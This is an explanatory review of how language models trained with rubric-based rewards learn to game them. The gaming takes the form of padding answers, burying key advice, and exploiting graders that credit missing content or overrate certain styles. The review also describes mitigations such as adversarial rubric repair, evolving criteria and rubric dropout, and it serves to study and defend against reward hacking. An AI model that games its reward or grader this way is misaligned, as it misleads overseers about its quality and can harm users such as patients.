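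Judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model on writing tasks almost every time. They also preferred it on dialogue tasks, though one of the two did so only narrowly. The small fall in the dialogue score came mostly from the criterion on repetition.

The rubrics partly explain these results. Naming an item without analysing it earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing. It earned nothing in science, because the criteria there require things like a derivation, which a model can't fake by mentioning it. Science answers still got worse, apparently because every rubric also gives points for correct, relevant material that nobody requested. Writing rubrics do this too, so the researchers leave open why writing improved. The domains differ in both their tasks and their rubrics, and four domains are too few to separate their effects.

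### Length as a rival explanation

Since the trained medical models wrote up to four times as much as the untrained one, the simplest explanation might be that long answers are bad and rubrics reward them. OpenAI takes this possibility seriously in its own reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a developer could raise a HealthBench score just by making a model wordier. OpenAI now adjusts the scores. It ran several models at different verbosity settings, measured how the score rose with length, and subtracts that amount:

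adjusted score = score − penalty × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

For every 500 characters above 2,000, an answer loses 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its hardest questions, and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' conversations. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. GPT-5.1 averaged 4,222 characters on HealthBench, so it loses about 13.3 points. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

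| Model | HealthBench score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first to last of these four, so it matters whether a developer applies it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, reports the highest score on HealthBench's hard questions among the models it compares, but that score is unadjusted, and OpenAI's penalty is steepest on those questions.

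The adjustment is fairly crude because a model told to write more adds useful content as well as padding, and the penalty treats both alike. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which derived a similar correction from two models and applied it to ten, warns that length still influences its adjusted scores.

Developers can also aim for the length that scores best. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents whose developers knew about the penalty and told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and its score went up. The shorter answers might be better for busy clinicians, but the higher score alone isn't enough to tell. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in its own models' prompts.

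Length alone doesn't seem to raise scores much. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that all six graders scored longer answers to the same question higher. But across whole sets of answers, the set from a model that wrote 2.3 times as much scored 0.868, about the same as the shorter set's 0.875. Longer answers to a given question earn more points because they usually cover more of the criteria. Most of these answers were only a few sentences long, so the result may not extend to 10,000-character replies.

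Training with rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a health model's answers shrank from 683 tokens to 425 after training with human-written rubrics, and to 364 with the paper's own method. The paper cautions that short answers don't rule out shortcuts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the role of length most directly and concludes that it is "the vehicle, not the cause". Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The models trained with grouped criteria did better than the model with the halved limit, even though their answers were about 50% longer.

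That may be slightly too strong, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The researchers also tried penalizing the model for drifting from its original way of writing. With a large penalty and additive scoring, answers averaged 4,100 characters and appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. The researchers attributed this to the model having almost stopped learning. With a smaller penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, in answers of 4,900 characters, which may be a better compromise than any row in the table above. Shortening answers therefore doesn't fix the problem, but no reward in these experiments produced very long answers that were also appropriate.

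### Missing criteria or additive scoring

The two main explanations are that the rubrics lack criteria against padding and error, and that adding up points lets a model make up for a serious failure with points earned elsewhere. The best evidence for the second is that grouping the criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

But some results from the same paper favour the first explanation. Adding a single criterion, for whether the answer dealt with the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, raised appropriateness under additive scoring from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method, because it measures much the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and giving formatting none did not improve appropriateness,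 which was 25.3, though it should have helped if the main problem were that important decisions get too little credit. This result makes sense if the model often includes the right decision but buries it, since a presence criterion gives a buried recommendation full credit.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations by changing the reward and training again. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and medical rubrics from RubricHub, much like Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric.

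| Reward used in training | Rubric coverage | Wins against the untrained model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria added up | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two extra criteria, against padding and errors | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The obvious fixes for missing criteria barely helped. With the two extra criteria, the model even met fewer of the absence criteria than it had before training. What worked was to grade the answer sentence by sentence and calculate its precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward was the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

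reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

An answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision gets 32%, while a simple average would give it 50%. A high score on one measure can't make up for a very low score on the other.

Another experiment by Ryu and colleagues complicates the view that sums are to blame, which this result appears to support. When they used the simple average instead, precision reached 55.3%, compared with 25.5% for the standard reward and 53.2% for the harmonic mean. So an additive reward can stop padding if half of it depends on precision. But coverage dropped to 26.2%, because the model made up for thin answers by making them precise.

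The explanations are compatible, since the missing penalties push the model towards padding and additive scoring lets it pad heavily. The missing penalties seem more important, because most of the loss in appropriateness remained after grouping.

A penalty also needs enough weight to matter. The single criterion that helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had the same weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of all the other criteria. An ordinary criterion added to a list of thirty has much less influence on a model.

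### Whether judges without a rubric are a fair standard

A caveat to the 68.0% win rate is that the reward favored correct and necessary sentences, and the judge was instructed to look for much the same qualities. Most of the evidence in this debate depends on such instructions.

Mahmoud and colleagues ask the judge to rate concision and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. An answer three times as long, with the same share of false claims, will therefore usually get a lower rating. That is defensible, because a patient who reads five false claims is worse off than one who reads two. But the fall in correctness ratings therefore doesn't show that a larger share of the model's claims were false.

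Different judging instructions can produce very different win rates. When Ryu and colleagues judged some of their models again with another team's instructions, one model's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't retest the models trained with ordinary additive scoring, so the second test doesn't show whether those models would still have lost.

Judges can also disagree under the same instructions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared 300 pairs of science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model 262 times and the untrained one 3 times. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model 15 times and the untrained one 151 times, and had no clear preference in the rest. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have disagreed about whether the added completeness was worth the loss of focus. People might disagree too,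 because a researcher surveying a field may want a complete answer, while the parent of a sick baby needs to know what to do.

In medicine the case for real harm is stronger, because it doesn't depend only on these overall preferences. Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, and the trained model did worse on them under all three graders. The size of the drop is much less certain, since it was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader but only 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65), but it does worst on complex responses, where it scores 0.45 against their 0.57.

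A better standard would be to have physicians choose between the two answers without seeing a rubric, as professionals did for GDPval. All three studies used language models for that comparison instead.

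## Making rubrics harder to game during training

Stronger graders, extra criteria, grouped criteria and length penalties mostly deal with problems developers already know about. Other methods search a rubric for weaknesses before training, change its criteria as the model changes, or keep varying which criteria count.

### Looking for bad answers that score well

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair a rubric before training by trying to cheat it. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes a rubric from the task alone. An attacker model then writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it. If the grader gives this answer full marks, a judge that hasn't seen the criteria decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, another model makes the smallest change to the rubric that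 would catch the fault. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model confirms that the rubric's other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, but stops early after three in a row without a change.

One of the paper's examples is a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

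Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was already known. Rubrics written straight from the task identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

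They also trained three small models on 2,000 user prompts, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though some margins were slim. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B won 39.6% of comparisons when trained with RubricArmor's rubrics and 40.0% with the best competing rubrics. After an adjustment for length, the figures were 33.6% and 31.9%, which suggests that RubricArmor's rubrics did less to encourage long answers.

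This is only indirect evidence about hacking, because the researchers didn't measure false credit during training. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also the attacker, the judge and the repairer, so a fault it doesn't recognize could go undetected in all three roles. And since models wrote all the rubrics, the experiments don't show how many faults the system would find in an expert's rubric.

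### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a competing method in *Chasing the Tail*. They refine rubrics by comparing strong answers, because they argue that grading errors at the top of the scale do the most damage.

Their argument starts from the usual compromise in training, which raises the score while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

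(probability before training) × e^(score / β)

where a smaller β lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose the untrained model's answers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the weight of an answer that scores 1 by about 22,000, and that of an answer that scores 0.5 by only about 150. More than 99% of the trained model's answers come from the top-scoring half.

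With a perfect grader, the trained model's answers would beat the untrained model's 90% of the time. If the grader ranked the worst half of the answers in reverse order, the win rate would still be 89.8%. If it ranked the best half in reverse, the win rate would fall to 59.5%. A rubric that only separates bad answers from decent ones therefore helps little once the model writes decent answers.

The calculation assumes that equally good answers get equal scores. Real graders violate this assumption when they reward padding or flattery, so the argument shows where errors matter most but doesn't cover every kind of hacking.

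To refine a rubric, the researchers collect answers from stronger models and score them with the current version. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to capture an important difference between them. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until a new criterion required them to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

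The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different stages of this process. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row instead uses answers from a wider set of strong models. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B on medical questions.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
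| After comparing one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| After comparing one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| After comparing four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| After comparing four pairs of great, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria, are the better evidence. They also show a gain, but a smaller one.

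The refined rubrics still worked poorly on strong answers. On pairs written by the stronger of two models, the rubric from the last row identified the better answer 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the original (ties counted as wrong). On pairs from the weaker model, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. In longer training runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly. Models trained on the refined rubrics also got worse, but much later.

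### Adding criteria as the model changes

People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate every habit the model will pick up. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the researchers collect eight answers from the current model and eight from an earlier version, and o3-mini compares them in pairs. It lists differences that the existing criteria miss and turns them into new criteria with weights. After removing duplicates, the researchers add about eight of these to the human-written rubric for that step.

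One example is a rubric that rewards an answer for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks under the original rubric, but comparing the two answers can turn the difference between them into a new criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They prove an upper limit on how far a training update can differ from the ideal one, and the limit shrinks as the total weight of the missing criteria shrinks. The proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't apply if a bad criterion is added.

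They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and scored it on human-written rubrics without the added criteria. Compared with training on the human-written rubrics alone, the score rose from 61.0% to 63.2% on general tasks and from 39.2% to 41.5% on expert science tasks. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain in the unadjusted rate. Adding the same general requirements to every prompt was less effective and lowered the score on general tasks to 59.4%.

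*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train a small model that searches the web and writes long reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results on each question and writes a set of permanent criteria. During training, it also reads the model's latest reports and searches, then adds positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. To keep the list short, a program removes added criteria on which every report gets the same score and, from the rest, keeps those whose scores vary most.

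Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of this gain didn't depend on the evolving criteria, since training without them lowered scores by at most 2 points on the three benchmarks used for that comparison. But the gap was still growing as training continued, as one would expect if a fixed rubric gradually becomes less useful. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training score didn't always mean better benchmark results.

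The rule for removing criteria drops the criterion against copying once every report avoids copying, because it no longer distinguishes between reports. The model could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 detects it and writes a new criterion.

### Rewriting criteria after the model's mistakes

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) changes both the existing criteria and how the grader applies them. Fan and Yoon were responding to graders' tendency to give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Some of the deletions may have been incomplete, but it's unlikely that most were.

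MetaRubric's grader gives each criterion separate scores for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there at all, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. A second, much smaller model also reads the answer and takes a multiple-choice quiz on facts the answer should contain. The model in training gets extra reward when the small model answers correctly.

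After each training stage, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, within limits that keep a "nice-to-have" from outweighing a "must-have". It can also reword a criterion if the model's answers show that it is unclear. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", because an answer could meet the first version just by mentioning that guidelines differ between regions. The system accepts a new wording only if it brings verdicts closer to a reference panel's on 20 held-out cases and a reviewer finds that the meaning hasn't changed.

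Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, was 72.4% with ordinary rubric training and 78.4% with MetaRubric. Its HealthBench accuracy score on hard questions rose from 10.6% to 13.0%, but another training algorithm with an unchanged rubric reached 13.3%. Without the rewording and reweighting, MetaRubric scored about 9.9%, so its new scoring method was not enough on its own. Each result comes from a single training run.

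### Scoring a different part of the rubric each time

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria as they are but drops a random share of them at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one criterion. The name comes from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training for much the same reason.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B without this protection, using medical rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to HealthBench's hard questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Constant leniency by GPT-4o-mini can't explain this divergence, because it would raise all of its scores by the same amount.

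An invented example shows how dropout works. Two memos on the office lease face six criteria with equal weights.

| Criterion (invented) | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| States the notice period | Met | Met |
| Gives the fee as $18,000 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends leaving or staying | Met | Not met |
| Gives a reason for the recommendation | Met | Not met |
| Uses headings | Not met | Met |
| Ends with a summary | Not met | Met |

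On the full rubric, memo A scores 67% and memo B scores 50%. If each training step keeps only three of the six criteria, there are 20 possible subsets. Memo A scores higher on 10 of them, the memos tie on 6, and memo B scores higher on 4. Averaged over all 20 subsets, their scores are still 67% and 50%.

All the answers to one prompt must be graded on the same three criteria because training compares their scores. If each memo had its own random set, two memos that met the same criteria as memo A could get very different scores. One graded on the first three rows would get 100% and one graded on the last three would get 33%, so training would favour the first even though it was no better.

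So dropout favours the same answers on average as the full rubric, but it makes narrow tricks less reliable. Headings earn nothing in the half of training steps where the headings criterion is dropped, while a memo that is better in many ways usually scores higher whichever criteria remain. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

The next table shows the reference grader's scores for Qwen3-8B. "Late" is the average from step 400 to step 600.

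| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. It mainly slowed the decline that followed, without stopping it. In science, the score with half the criteria dropped fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

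The medical gain of about 2 points could be chance. Two training runs of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the medical rubrics with half the criteria dropped had late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout scored 23.2%. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because the model can still earn points from whichever copy remains. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Rubric Dropout* also tests a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. Grouping improved the late score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two fields and three model sizes, although for Qwen3-4B in medicine the result depends on which pair of runs one compares.

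Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers lowered the medical score late in training to 27.0%. This raises some doubt about DR Tulu's preference for criteria on which scores vary widely. But DR Tulu applies that preference to newly written criteria, which may have lost less of their usefulness than those in a fixed rubric.

### What each method costs

Dropout is by far the cheapest of these methods because it needs a small change to the code that calculates the reward and no extra grading. Using the reference grader throughout training instead would be much more expensive, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

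RubricArmor and Chasing the Tail need many model calls to repair each rubric, but developers only have to do this once and can reuse the repaired rubrics in later training runs. Chasing the Tail also needs answers from models stronger than the one in training, and a leading developer may not have stronger models.

Methods that add criteria during training need more computation as training goes on. Rezaei and colleagues make eight comparisons per prompt at each step, then grade every answer on about eight extra criteria. Their general rubrics start with 10.4 criteria on average, so this nearly doubles the grading. DR Tulu's final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, though much of that went into writing long reports and searching the web. Expensive models weren't essential, since the average after 1,000 steps only fell from 59.6 to 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, replaced both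 GPT models as rubric writer and grader.

A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start by using dropout and repairing the rubrics for the most important tasks. The two methods should work together, since repair changes the rubric and dropout changes how training uses it, but these studies didn't test the combination.

### Whether the expert's intent survives

An expert's rubric records a judgement about what matters, and any method that changes the rubric may change that judgement. Dropout carries the least risk of this because it keeps the criteria and their relative weights the same. But it drops a vital criterion, such as telling a patient to call an ambulance, as often as a trivial one. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting some criteria but doesn't test this.

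Rezaei and colleagues keep the human-written criteria unchanged but add new ones. If the new criteria carry similar weights, the human-written share of a typical general rubric falls from 100% to about 57%. The model still did better on the original human criteria, so on average the additions don't seem to have pulled it away from what the experts wanted.

MetaRubric carries the greatest risk. It changed 45.2% of the 10,448 physician-written HealthBench criteria used in training, though many of the changes were probably slight, since the average length rose only from 41 words to 46. The system compares each proposed wording with the original, but GPT-5.4-mini acts as training grader, proposer, reviewer and reference panel. If it misinterprets a physician's intent, nothing in the process is likely to correct the error.

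One result suggests the changes did more than clarify the physicians' meaning. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final, revised rubrics, it scored only 9.0% on HealthBench's hard questions, barely above the untrained model's 8.8%. Ordinary training with the original rubrics reached 10.6%. Fan and Yoon think the revisions help because they match the mistakes the model is making at the time. That is plausible, but it also means the final rubrics aren't simply better versions of the originals. Developers who revise expert criteria should have the experts check at least a sample of the changes.

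### Reporting results with a different rubric and grader

A model's score on the training rubric is poor evidence that the developer has protected the rubric from gaming, whatever method they used. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical runs, the late training score was 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with half the criteria dropped, so the unprotected model looked slightly better by that score alone.

Using a new rubric with the same grader doesn't stop the gaming. HealthBench's hard questions shared no prompts with the medical training set, yet the score GPT-4o-mini gave the trained model on them still rose to 72% while the reference score fell. The model had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini overrates, even under rubrics the model had never trained on.

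In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, even strong graders preferred the padded answers when they used the training rubric, so changing only the grader isn't enough. A fair report needs both a grader and a rubric that were not used in training. Two rubrics can still share a gap, such as too few absence criteria, so it also helps to have people compare some answers without a rubric.

Most of these studies only partly separate the grading used in training from the grading used for reported results. Rezaei and colleagues come close to full separation, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training grader and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the reported scores, but their training and test rubrics come from the same collections. Yang and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1-mini and reported results from GPT-4.1, while Fan and Yoon trained with GPT-5.4-mini and reported results from GPT-5.5. In both cases the second grader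 is stronger, but models from the same company may be lenient in similar ways.

The training and test prompts need to be separate as well. *Rubric Dropout* built its science training set from ResearchQA, the benchmark it also used for testing, so it reported results only on the 368 of 703 test prompts that didn't appear in training. Developers should use a third set of prompts to choose a dropout rate and decide when to stop training. If they instead try five rates on the test prompts and report the best result, some of the apparent gain will be luck.
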